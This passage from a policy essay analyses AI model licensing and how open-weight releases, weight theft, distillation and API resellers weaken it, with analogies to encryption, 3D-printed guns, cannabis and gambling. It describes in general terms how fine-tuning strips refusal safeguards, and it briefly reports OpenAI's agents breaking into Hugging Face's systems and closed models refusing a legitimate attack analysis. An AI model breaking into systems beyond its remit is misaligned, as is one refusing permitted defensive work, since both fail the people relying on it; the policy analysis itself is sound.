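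Poor tests are a problem for every kind of frontier model, and Carpenter and Ezell consider them perhaps the most serious obstacle. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage and can estimate from trials how often it happens, but AI testers mostly find the failures they have thought of. Financial regulators had the same difficulty before 2008, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

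Drug companies would also find it hard to sell an unapproved medicine openly, because insurers wouldn't pay for it. Carpenter and Ezell describe the insurance market as a de facto regulator, and AI has no equivalent yet. Even the FDA's control is incomplete. Companies had promised 85 studies of drugs approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26 of those commitments.

Carpenter and Ezell don't conclude that approval is impossible for AI. In 1906, American law let officials inspect ordinary medicines and remove them from sale, but not veto them beforehand, and the tests and institutions that make approval work took decades to develop. AI regulators could get some of the same visibility much sooner by monitoring chips and data centres, but they would still have no way to recall a copied model file.

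AI models are easier to copy than drugs or nuclear reactors because they are files. A thief who steals a drug's formula still has to buy chemicals and manufacture every tablet. Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open-weight model, totals about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer that in three and a half hours, and a second copy costs no more than the storage. Running the model takes much more hardware than storing it. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, lists a set-up with 64 or more AI chips.

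### How long safeguards last

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who downloads the weights escapes the developer's monitoring and can retrain the model to stop refusing.

Henderson and Lemley (2024) wrote in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that no method could reliably prevent harmful modification of an open-weight model, though researchers were trying to make it more expensive. In work presented in 2025, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues re-examined two such safeguards whose designers had reported that they resisted retraining, and found that fairly small changes to the attack defeated them.

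Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model has worked better than training the model to withhold it. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues (2025) removed material related to biological threats from their models' training text. The resulting models withstood more than ten times as much hostile retraining as models with earlier kinds of protection, and lost little of their general ability. But they could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it, and they were far smaller than frontier models. The method probably helps less with hacking, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge to find flaws.

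In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, found that users can remove the guardrails from a released model, share copies and run them where nobody can monitor them, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* (2026). AISI called this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has since observed Russian hackers adapting and retraining open models instead of developing their own.

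A regulator deciding whether to license the publication of weights should therefore assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and test what the model can do without them. OpenAI ran a similar test before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It fine-tuned the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, and concluded that even this version was less capable than o3, a closed model it already sold. But someone may later find a way to get more capability out of the same weights, and the regulator could not then correct its decision.

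### Routes around a licence

Open release is the simplest way for unlicensed models to become available, and it is legal wherever no licence is required. Many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. Tom's Hardware reported that eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, were open-weight, and that Chinese companies had built seven of them. An American regulator could fine an American developer for publishing weights without permission, but it would have much less power over a developer in Hangzhou with no American office, bank account or licence.

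A thief could also release a model that its developer meant to keep closed. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND identified 38 ways attackers might steal weights, from bribing employees to breaking into data centres. A developer can slow a theft by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, stealing a model the size of Kimi K3 would take two weeks instead of three and a half hours, giving security staff a reasonable chance of noticing. A thief gets the model but not the people and hardware needed to build its successor, so a single theft loses value as better models appear.

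A developer can distil a model without access to its weights. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might have in a month or two, so limiting each customer's use would not have stopped it. Anthropic had to find patterns across many accounts. A licence could require developers to look for such patterns and share what they find, but it could do little about a model trained on the exchanges. That model's weights would differ from the original's, so a regulator could not recognise it as a copy by comparing files.

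Resellers let people misuse the licensed models themselves. They get access to a closed model through stolen or falsely registered accounts, then sell that access to people the developer would refuse or charge more.

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) attributes the rise to hacking software that directs AI agents, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Much of this software began as tools for testing a company's own defences. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that one security firm had found 10,848 services running such tools on 8,105 machines, although some may have been doing legitimate tests.

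The attackers were faster, cheaper and more persistent than people working without AI, but the NCSC said they exploited familiar weaknesses and that ordinary security measures would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. The attacks are also fairly easy to detect for now.

This is good evidence that criminals use both open models and resold access, but the published accounts don't show how many attacks used each. This matters for licensing because stricter customer checks by a few licence holders would cut off much of the attackers' supply if most of them use resold access. If most use open models, the checks would mainly lead the remaining attackers to download one, which is an easy switch because some hacking software works with either kind of model.

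### The gap between open and closed models

How much a licence can reduce misuse depends on how soon an unlicensed model can do the same things. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured on 3 December 2026 how many days open-weight models took to match closed models' scores. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

Open models seem to be further behind in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from several tests. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart published the result in *The Epoch Brief* in October 2026.

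| Estimate | What it compares | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General scores | December 2026 | 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) |
| Barry | Hacking ability, several tests combined | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Length of task a model can complete | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| AISI, in The Decoder | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | July 2026 | 4–7 months |

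AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025, so it concluded that open models were catching up. Its shortest figure comes from 70 separate tasks. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long attack without help. One simulation has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Real intruders also need to plan long attacks, but AISI tested only a few networks and gave this result less weight.

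Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, also estimated that the length of task an open model can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. This seems unlikely, because a developer that learns partly by distilling closed models can get close to them more easily than overtake them, and Epoch's later measurement gives no sign that the gap in hacking is closing so fast.

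All these estimates compare the best open model with the best closed one on the market, but few people can run the best open model at home. On the general index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the top model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below it. A criminal group can rent a server, but it needs a provider willing to rent it one.

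Refusing a licence for a dangerous closed model would keep its abilities from the public for roughly three to seven months, unless foreign developers held back too. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that a delay of about six months is useful because the companies with the best models could warn everyone else and help them prepare. The essay predicts that criminals will eventually do serious damage with open models. It still argues against spending political effort on a ban now, because governments tend to overreact once people get hurt and will probably impose a ban after the first big attack.

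A ban passed after an attack would leave every existing copy of the models in circulation. It could only stop attackers from getting better models, and only if China joined in. That may be tolerable for hacking, since old attacks stop working as people repair their software. It is much riskier for biological weapons, because nobody can patch the human body. The essay openly accepts part of this risk. It predicts that the first AI-assisted biological attacks will be small, but acknowledges that AI could improve so quickly that the first one is not.

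### Chips and data centres

Chips are easier to control than files because they are physical and expensive, very few companies can make the best ones, and they need large buildings and a lot of electricity. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the high-end chips used in AI data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023. A government can therefore regulate them without affecting most other computing.

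The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China for years, but Chinese developers could rent time on the same chips in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers of advanced chips need a licence if they know the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a company from China or certain other countries access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit applies to one data centre or several linked ones. It equals the power of about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

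The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a data centre in Malaysia starts renting too much computing power to a Chinese developer next year, its operator will need an American licence. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one. Suppliers are supposed to check who the data centre's customers are and who owns those customers, and to treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that the rule can apply when someone else rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

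The threshold is low enough to obstruct the training of new frontier models. At the rate assumed earlier for a single chip, 750 chips would take just over a year to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, and more than a century for one of 10²⁷. But a company would still have plenty of room to use existing models. Mozilla's figure is 64 chips for one copy of Kimi K3, so a company could run about 11 copies without reaching the limit, and could also fine-tune them. The rule may slow the supply of new open-weight models from China, but it won't affect, and wasn't designed to affect, the ones people have already downloaded.

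Its legal basis is uncertain. The department had previously advised that export rules didn't cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had also supported a bill to give it this power, apparently because it thought it needed one. A data centre that loses business may well ask a court to decide.

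The same rule abolished the closest thing the United States had to an export licence for models. In January 2025, the Biden administration had required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, as Wiley Rein's *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI* (2025) explains. Officials would normally have refused applications to export to countries outside a list of allies. The requirement didn't cover open-weight models, and the government never enforced it.

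#### Chips that need a key

O'Gara and colleagues discuss chips that would work only with a valid digital licence, an idea they call offline licensing. In one design, the manufacturer builds protected memory, a meter and a counter into each chip. The regulator sends the owner a signed permit for a certain amount of computing. The chip checks the signature, measures its own work and stops when it has used up the allowance. The counter can only go up, so the owner can't reuse a permit. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a permit for 3 × 10²¹ operations would keep a chip working for about three months.

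Such a system would make revocation much easier. Officials who hesitate to shut down a large developer would have to sign a new permit every few months to keep it running, so inaction would stop the developer instead of protecting it. The system would also work against an owner abroad who ignored American courts.

O'Gara and colleagues expect attackers, possibly including governments, to tamper with the chips. The regulator couldn't tell from a meter whether an owner was running a dangerous model or a weather forecast, so it would still need inspectors or further technology. Nobody can add protected hardware to the millions of chips already in use. Whoever held the signing keys could switch off another country's hospitals and banks along with its AI developers, which gives other countries a good reason to buy chips elsewhere.

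Checking where chips are would be less drastic. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip responds to a coded request from a trusted server within four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 600 kilometres each way, so the chip must be within that distance of the server. A regulator could use several servers to narrow down the location and detect that a chip sold to Malaysia had moved to China. But this would not reveal who was renting the chip.

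### Hosting sites, payments and commercial users

Most people download open models from a few well-known websites, the largest of which is Hugging Face. A government could order such a site to remove an unlicensed model. Image models provide a test of how well this works. In 2025, Will Hawkins and colleagues at the University of Oxford reported finding nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants for making fake pictures of particular people, overwhelmingly women. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times.

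Most of the variants were on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. In May 2025, after weeks of pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models that depicted real people. Public criticism had not led to such a ban. By July, according to the news site 404 Media, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the removed models to Hugging Face. That is about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted, so the ban probably put many of the models out of casual users' reach, although some may have moved to less visible sites.

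A frontier model is harder to host in secret than these small files. Ten thousand downloads of Kimi K3 would transfer nearly 16,000 terabytes, which is expensive for a website. File-sharing networks avoid the expense by having users pass pieces of the file to one another, and a site in another country could refuse to remove it. Removal is therefore more useful against amateurs than against an intelligence service or an organised gang, which needs only one copy.

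Payment controls can't stop someone from downloading a model for free, but anyone without suitable chips has to rent them to run it. ControlAI's compute licence would require cloud companies to verify these customers, and governments could also require the companies to look for signs of large-scale hacking. Resellers of stolen access also need to collect money, though many can use cryptocurrency.

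Commercial users are the easiest to control. A hospital or an insurance company has auditors, assets and a reputation, and would probably stop using an unlicensed model as soon as a law required it. A government could also refuse contracts to companies that use unlicensed models. These rules would give developers who want business customers a strong reason to get a licence. They would do little to prevent attacks, because hospitals and insurers are unlikely to carry them out.

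### Two earlier attempts to control files

The United States has twice used export licences to control files that people could copy for almost nothing. In the early 1990s it classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required the State Department's permission. Officials readily allowed products with keys only 40 bits long, a length that allows about a trillion possible keys. In 1995 the French computer scientist Damien Doligez found one of these keys in eight days by using about 120 computers to try possible keys.

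The American programmer Phil Zimmermann had released a much stronger encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy, in 1991. Others put it on the internet and it soon spread abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case without charging him. The export rules exempted printed books, so Zimmermann's supporters published the program's code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned a later version back into a computer. The State Department let the engineer Phil Karn export a textbook containing encryption code but refused to let him export the same code on a floppy disk, and a judge upheld the refusal in 1996.

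In 1999, however, a federal appeals court in California ruled for Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his encryption code, and held that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government removed most of the restrictions. People who published source code online then usually only had to tell officials where it was. That April, another appeals court held that the Constitution protects source code as speech, but it did not decide how far the government could regulate it. The courts therefore never finally decided whether the licensing system had been legal.

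Licensing did restrict companies, though. Netscape gave most foreign customers a browser with weak 40-bit encryption and kept the stronger one for Americans. In 2015, researchers discovered that many websites still accepted the old export-grade encryption and that attackers could exploit it. The rules had made law-abiding customers less safe, while anyone who wanted strong encryption could download Zimmermann's program.

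In May 2013 a Texas group called Defense Distributed posted the design files for the Liberator, a single-shot, 3D-printable plastic pistol. Users downloaded the files about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the group to take them down, under the same export rules it had once applied to encryption, but copies were already on file-sharing sites.

Defense Distributed sued the government, and in 2016 a federal appeals court refused to let it post its gun designs while the case continued. The majority ruled this way partly because files posted online would stay there more or less forever, even if the government eventually won. The Trump administration settled in 2018 and agreed to allow publication, but several states objected and a judge in Seattle blocked the change on procedural grounds. The Commerce Department then took over responsibility for most of these files, and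 anyone who wants to post ready-to-print gun designs on the open internet has needed a licence since.

The designs have improved anyway. In 2020 an anonymous group released plans for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic weapon that needs no commercially made gun parts. Police in several European countries have seized FGC-9s, and rebels in Myanmar have used them in combat.

In both cases, companies and well-known publishers obeyed the restrictions, while people who wanted the files could still get them. AI differs in the equipment needed. Zimmermann's program ran on an ordinary home computer, and a 3D printer costs a few hundred dollars. The best open-weight models need dozens of data-centre chips, so governments can restrict the hardware, which they could not do with encryption and have hardly done with guns. This control will weaken as smaller models improve.

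A developer challenging a licence requirement for publishing weights would also have a weaker free speech claim than Bernstein had. Programmers write source code and read one another's, but nobody can learn an idea by reading a trillion weights, so a court might well treat the weights as a working part of a machine. In 2001 a federal appeals court in New York accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was a form of speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order was aimed at what the program did. The judges in the gun case were troubled that publication could not be undone. The same is true of weights, and it favours a government that acts before publication.

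### The terms attached to a download

Some developers attach their own conditions to open-weight models, including bans on harassment, disinformation or weapons work. Contractor and colleagues wanted developers to do this more widely. Henderson and Lemley doubt that courts would enforce most of these conditions, even though politicians and companies often treat them as an effective safeguard.

A software licence normally works because others need the copyright owner's permission to copy the program, and the owner can attach conditions to that permission. But copyright protects human expression, and an automatic process produces a model's weights. If the weights have no copyright, users may not need the developer's permission to copy them, and breaking the licence's conditions does not infringe copyright.

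The developer could sue for breach of contract instead. Some American courts will not enforce a contract that forbids people to copy something copyright law leaves free. Even where a court would, a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Someone who downloads a model from the developer's page may have accepted the terms, but a person who gets the file from a friend or a file-sharing site has not. The developer also has to find out who misused its model, and it receives no records of how downloaded copies are used. Conditions that forbid users to build a competing model are even harder to enforce, because courts may regard them as anti-competitive.

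Developers have done little to disprove Henderson and Lemley's argument. By the end of 2024, some had suspended users' accounts, but none had asked a court to award damages or order a user to stop, even though many people had used image models to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent, which the models' terms typically prohibited. Henderson and Lemley note that the developers are often large companies that could afford to sue.

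California's AI Transparency Act nevertheless relies partly on licence terms. It requires large providers to put hidden markers in the images and other media their systems generate. A provider that licenses its system to another company must require that company to keep the markers working, and must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the company has removed them. The Act also requires the company to stop using the system, so the state can enforce the condition even if the private contract fails. This is practical when the user is a business that the state can locate, but it would be almost useless against an anonymous person with a copy on a rented server.

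Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, argues that open developers should face the same legal duties as everyone else, with a narrow exemption for scientific research. To qualify, an organisation would have to be a non-profit whose main purpose was research, forbid commercial use, and give access only to verified researchers. Checking who receives the weights would reduce the number of careless users, but Meta gave LLaMA only to approved applicants in 2023, and the weights leaked publicly within about a week.

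Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to ban harmful uses directly, so that the state could prosecute offenders whether or not they had agreed to a developer's terms. San Francisco's city attorney took roughly this approach in August 2024, suing the owners of websites that used altered open models to produce fake nude pictures. The city didn't need the developers' terms because it relied on public law, but it did need owners it could sue.

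## How unlicensed models change what a licence is worth

Customers who switch to a free model stop paying the licence holder, so unlicensed models weaken the threat of revocation even if nobody misuses them. If a free substitute cuts the extra profit in the base example from $10 billion to $4 billion a year, the value of the licence falls from $100 billion to $40 billion. The same 20% chance of losing it then deters only breaches worth up to $8 billion, instead of $20 billion.

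The profit a licence holder keeps depends on how far the substitute lags and on who may legally use it. Suppose the longest lag a customer will accept is spread evenly across customers from zero to 12 months. If free models lag by 4.8 months, 60% of customers switch and the licence holder keeps 40% of its profit, the $4 billion in the example. It would keep half with a six-month lag and a quarter with a three-month lag.

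Now suppose $3 billion of the original profit came from hospitals, banks and government agencies that may use only licensed models. If free models lag by 4.8 months, the holder keeps $5.8 billion a year, and the licence deters breaches worth up to $11.6 billion. Even if free models caught up completely, the holder would earn $3 billion a year from these customers, enough to deter breaches worth up to $6 billion.

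Many customers have been slow to switch to open models. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, cite research finding that switching from closed models in 2025 would have cut average prices by over 70% and saved customers $25 billion. They work for a16z, a venture capital firm that opposes licensing, and they present the savings as a reason to promote open models. But the figure also shows that customers were willing to pay much more for closed models, perhaps because those were better or easier to run.

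### Legal and illegal cannabis

Canada legalised cannabis nationally in October 2018. In a 2024 government survey, about 72% of users said they got their cannabis from a legal source, up from 37% in 2019, according to StratCann's *Only about 5% of cannabis purchases in Canada come from irregular sources*. Only 3% named an illegal source, but 15% named a social one, such as a friend, who may have bought it illegally.

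Estimates based on money give illegal sellers a larger share. StratCann reports that Statistics Canada put the legal cannabis industry's contribution to the economy in 2024 at C$8.3 billion and the illegal industry's at nearly C$2.6 billion, or about 24% of the total. *Transitions to legal cannabis markets* combined a national health survey with the reported spending of 5,656 users and estimated total spending of C$6.72 billion in the year to September 2022. Its figure for legal spending came within two percentage points of official sales records, but no records exist for checking its figure for illegal spending.

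Licensed suppliers provide only about 40% of the cannabis that Californians consume, and MMJDaily reports that this share has been stable. Illegal growers produced an estimated 11.4 million pounds in 2024, compared with 1.4 million from licensed growers, according to MJBizDaily's *Legal California cannabis production increases by double digits, report says* (2025). The estimate for illegal growers is very uncertain, and the California State Assembly's *2024 Market Report Briefing* (2025) gives a range of 7.0 to 16.3 million pounds. Most of the illegal crop leaves the state, so it doesn't compete with California's licensed shops.

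The California Department of Cannabis Control's *California Cannabis Market Outlook* (2025) attributes the high cost of producing licensed cannabis to taxes, fees and compliance. But Canadian governments earn C$0.45 of every dollar spent on legal cannabis, according to Statistics Canada's *Alcohol and cannabis sales in Canada, April 2024 to March 2025*, and licensed sellers have a much larger share of the market there than in California. Canada also limits a packet of edible cannabis to 10 milligrams of THC, the main intoxicant, while California allows 100.

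A California State Senate paper concluded that it was hard to separate the effect of tax from other causes. For example, many Californian cities and counties don't allow cannabis shops, and growers who supply states where cannabis is illegal can easily sell some of their crop in California. Raids on illegal farms have had some effect, since unlicensed production is about what it was before the current licensing law, but they haven't raised the licensed share.

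### Online gambling in Britain

Licensed companies' share of British gambling fell from 97% in 2019 to 92% in 2025, according to H2 Gambling Capital's *UK Offshore Gambling Market Reaches Stakes of £16.6bn in 2025* (2026). Illegal operators' revenue after paying winnings rose from about £200 million to £685 million over the same period. Evans (2026), in *H2 report finds offshore online market growth linked to tax hike*, explains that H2 starts with visits to illegal websites, adjusts for the time people spend there, and multiplies by a "spend coefficient" because illegal sites attract heavier gamblers. If the true coefficient were half H2's figure, illegal revenue would be half H2's estimate.

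Racing Post's *Illegal bookmakers now control nine per cent of UK market* compares the 9% estimate with one from the consultancy Regulus, which put the illegal share of online betting at 5.3%, up from 2.1% in 2018. The Gambling Commission said in *Illegal online gambling* (2025) that it could not yet produce a reliable estimate of its own. It distrusts surveys because gamblers remember their spending badly and often don't know whether a site has a licence. Comparing visits to legal and illegal sites is more promising, but an error of half a percentage point in the licensed share would change the estimate by £34.5 million.

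The Commission tracks the time people spend on illegal sites. Livesley (2026), in *Illegal gambling*, found no sustained growth over the 21 months to February 2026, although more people now use software that hides their visits. This is hard to reconcile with H2's finding that illegal revenue doubled between 2023 and 2025, unless most of the growth came before mid-2024.

A large tax rise has since tested how easily gamblers switch to unlicensed sites. The UK government's *The Tax Treatment of Remote Gambling* (2025) announced that the duty on online casino games would rise from 21% to 40% of operators' takings in April 2026. H2 Gambling Capital's *H2 Analysis of UK Online Tax Increase* (2025) forecast that this and a later rise in betting duty would cut the licensed share to 84% overall and 80% for online gaming. Tupikova's *Remote Gaming Duty Receipts Doubled to £590m in July* (2026) reports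 that receipts in July, the first month to reflect the new rate, were 108% higher than a year earlier. The higher rate alone would have raised receipts by about 90%, so taxed takings apparently grew by about 9%.

One month is too short to settle the matter, because companies planned to recover some of the tax by cutting bonuses, and gamblers may take a while to notice. By July, H2 was forecasting that the illegal share of online gambling would rise from 10% in 2025 to 22% in 2031, according to PressGiochi's *La stretta fiscale del Governo consegna un jackpot al mercato illegale* (2026).

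Regulus also blamed a £5 limit on each online slot spin, which took effect in April 2025, for sending gamblers to illegal sites. Yet *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that licensed casinos' online revenue rose 14.8% to £5.7 billion in the following year. Some heavy gamblers may have left, but not enough to stop the licensed market from growing.

Licensed sellers kept roughly nine-tenths of British gambling and three-quarters of Canadian cannabis despite heavy taxes and strict rules. Licensed AI developers might keep a smaller share of their market. Customers have to search for an illegal casino, and it may refuse to pay them if they win. An open-weight model, however, is free to download from a well-known website and legal to use in most places. If a government prohibited businesses from using unlicensed models, the AI market would probably look more like Canadian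 cannabis, because ordinary buyers tend to buy legally when a licensed seller is convenient.

### Four ways to respond

A licence holder that is losing customers to unlicensed rivals can comply and accept the loss, ask for looser conditions, ask the government to act against the rivals, or publish weights of its own. British gambling companies have made both requests. Their trade body cited H2's figures when it argued that financial checks must not inconvenience customers, and companies responding to the tax consultation called for stronger action against illegal sites. The government raised the tax anyway, but gave the Gambling Commission £26 million over three years to fight illegal operators.

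No AI developer holds a deployment licence yet, but developers of closed models already lose some customers because of their own safeguards. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to use commercial closed models to analyse records of the attack. The models refused on security grounds, so it used open models on its own computers, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). A licence that required such refusals would lead more customers to switch to open models, including some with good reasons for their requests.

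A month earlier, in June, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models, and the company called the order disproportionate because other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, offered the same capability. The Next Web points out that defenders of open models make the same argument, that a restriction takes a capability away only from people who follow the rules. Once a rival has caught up, any licence holder could make this argument against almost any condition, so a regulator would need to test the rival's model before accepting it.

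#### The July 2026 letter

Lobbying over unlicensed rivals intensified when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese developers accused of distilling American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had been warning officials about the dangers of powerful open models. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that both stood to benefit from closer scrutiny of these models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones, though the United States had no detailed safety standards for either.

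On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies published an open letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The letter (text in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026) had more than 270 signatories by 3 August. The signatories argued that open models lower prices, free customers from dependence on one supplier and help defenders against cyberattacks. They accepted that nobody can recall released weights. They wanted narrow legal measures against unlawful copying through distillation, because developers also use the technique legitimately.

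The signatories had commercial interests too. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models, whoever made them. Google and OpenAI signed within days, although they mostly sell closed models. Both also publish the weights of weaker models, which lets them compete with free rivals while keeping their best models closed. A company that sells only its newest model loses little by giving away a weaker one, especially if customers would otherwise download a competitor's. Meta moved the other way in April 2026, when it released its first closed model, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

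Anthropic didn't sign. In its reply, published a few days later, Amodei said that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". He thought it pointless to ban American businesses from using Chinese models, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips for China, action against large-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

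All three would also help Anthropic's business. Chip controls and action against distillation would keep rivals further behind, and universal testing would impose on open developers some of the costs Amodei wants closed developers to bear. But the ban Amodei rejected would probably have been worth more to the company, because its paying customers are largely the legitimate businesses the ban would have covered. Amodei acknowledged that such a ban would protect American developers from competition. Commercial interest alone therefore doesn't easily explain the company's position.

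The law firm Mishcon de Reya found it odd that an industry that had faced lawsuits over training on allegedly pirated books would complain about the distillation campaign, in which others trained on its models' answers. Even if the complaint is hypocritical, distillation can reduce the value of a licence. A developer that copies a licensed model's abilities without paying for the original research or the required tests can afford to give the result away.

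Amodei conceded that testing every capable model would be difficult because Chinese developers would have to take part, which would require their government's agreement. Until China agrees, strict tests would raise costs mainly for developers that the American government can regulate.

### Who gains from strict conditions

Developers outside a licensing regime gain when its conditions get stricter. Suppose free models lag licensed ones by six months, so half of the customers in the example have switched. If a licensing authority then delays every licensed release by three months, the lag customers see falls to three months and the share who have switched rises to three-quarters. The outside developers gain a quarter of the market without improving their models.

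Unlicensed sellers can turn a licence condition into a selling point, as in British online gambling. Licensed websites must turn away anyone who has signed up to GamStop, a scheme through which people bar themselves from gambling online. When the Gambling Commission looked at the searches that lead people to illegal sites in August 2025, the three most common of those it could measure were all versions of "casinos not on GamStop". They had an estimated volume of 15,000, compared with 1,220 for "crypto casino". The condition protects many people, but it also gives illegal sites a market among those whom licensed sites must refuse.

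An AI developer outside the regime could similarly advertise a model that never refuses a request. The small biology laboratory in the earlier example, which a cautious licence holder turned away, might well download one. A foreign open-weight developer would therefore have good reason to want strict American licensing, as long as it could still supply American customers. The American companies that signed the July letter opposed restrictions, presumably because they expected the rules to cover them too.

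Unlicensed sellers can also advertise more when licence holders advertise less. The licensed gambling industry's trade body, writing in PoliticsHome, expected licensed companies to cut advertising by 9.2% in a year, to £1.1 billion, while unlicensed operators increased theirs by 32%. These are a lobby group's figures, and its members were also cutting costs because of the tax rise. But if the figures are roughly right, restraint by licence holders has reduced total gambling advertising much less than it has reduced their own.

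### Weaker licences or weaker licence holders

Open models weaken a licensing system that relies on companies wanting to keep a valuable licence. A licensed company that loses customers to open models gives up less if its licence is revoked. It also has less money for the tests the licence requires, and it may be tempted to cut safety spending before other spending.

The other view is that open models usefully limit how licence holders can use their power. When a free substitute reduces the holder's profit by $6 billion a year, customers keep much of the money they were paying for the deterrent. Customers can also leave a supplier that refuses reasonable requests or slants its answers. Astral Codex Ten compares people who own their AI models to free yeomen, and people who use a company's models on its terms to serfs. A licence holder with less money and fewer captive customers would find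 it harder to lobby for weaker rules.

Substitutes can make the threat of revocation more believable, because the company's customers could switch to a good free model. If the licence's value falls from $100 billion to $40 billion but the chance of revocation after detection rises from 2% to 5%, the largest breach deterred stays at $1 billion. If the chance rises above 5%, the less valuable licence would deter larger breaches than the original did.

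Competition from open models helps only with misconduct by the licence holder. A free model gives customers an alternative to an overcharging or careless company, but attackers can use it too. Different dangers therefore call for different policies. Such competition is a reasonable check on high prices and political influence, but a poor one on biological weapons, where a single user can do the damage.

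### How long a lead is enough

A slow licensing process can use up the lead that makes the licence valuable. Suppose again that free models lag by six months and every customer can switch. Without review, the licence holder earns $5 billion a year. If each release waits three months for review while free models keep improving, the holder earns $2.5 billion a year, and its licence is worth $25 billion.

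The developer would regain $2.5 billion a year by skipping the reviews. If it thinks skipping them carries a 20% chance of losing the licence, the expected loss is $5 billion and it will comply. If it thinks the chance is 5%, the expected loss is $1.25 billion and it will skip them.

The table shows the lag beyond which complying always pays better in this example. In the middle column, $3 billion of the original $10 billion in profit comes from customers who may use only licensed models.

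| Chance that a breach costs the company its licence | Three-month review, every customer may switch | Three-month review, some customers need a licensed model | One-week review, every customer may switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.5 months | Any lag | 10 days |
| 5% | 9 months | 4 months | 3 weeks |
| 1% | 14 months | 13 months | 11 weeks |

Open models now lag by roughly three to seven months, depending on the measure. With a three-month review, that lag is enough only if revocation is fairly likely or the law reserves some customers for licensed models. With a one-week review, the lag is enough even if the chance of revocation is 1%.

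These thresholds depend on the invented spread of customers. They may also be too high, because open developers that distil released models have to wait for the release too, so a review would delay some of the copies along with the original. The length of the review still matters a great deal. At a 5% chance of losing the licence, cutting the review from three months to one would reduce the lag needed from nine months to three. With a three-month review, chip controls and action against distillation would have to put open models another six months behind to achieve the same result.

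## Does a deployment licence control the developer's own use and its customers?

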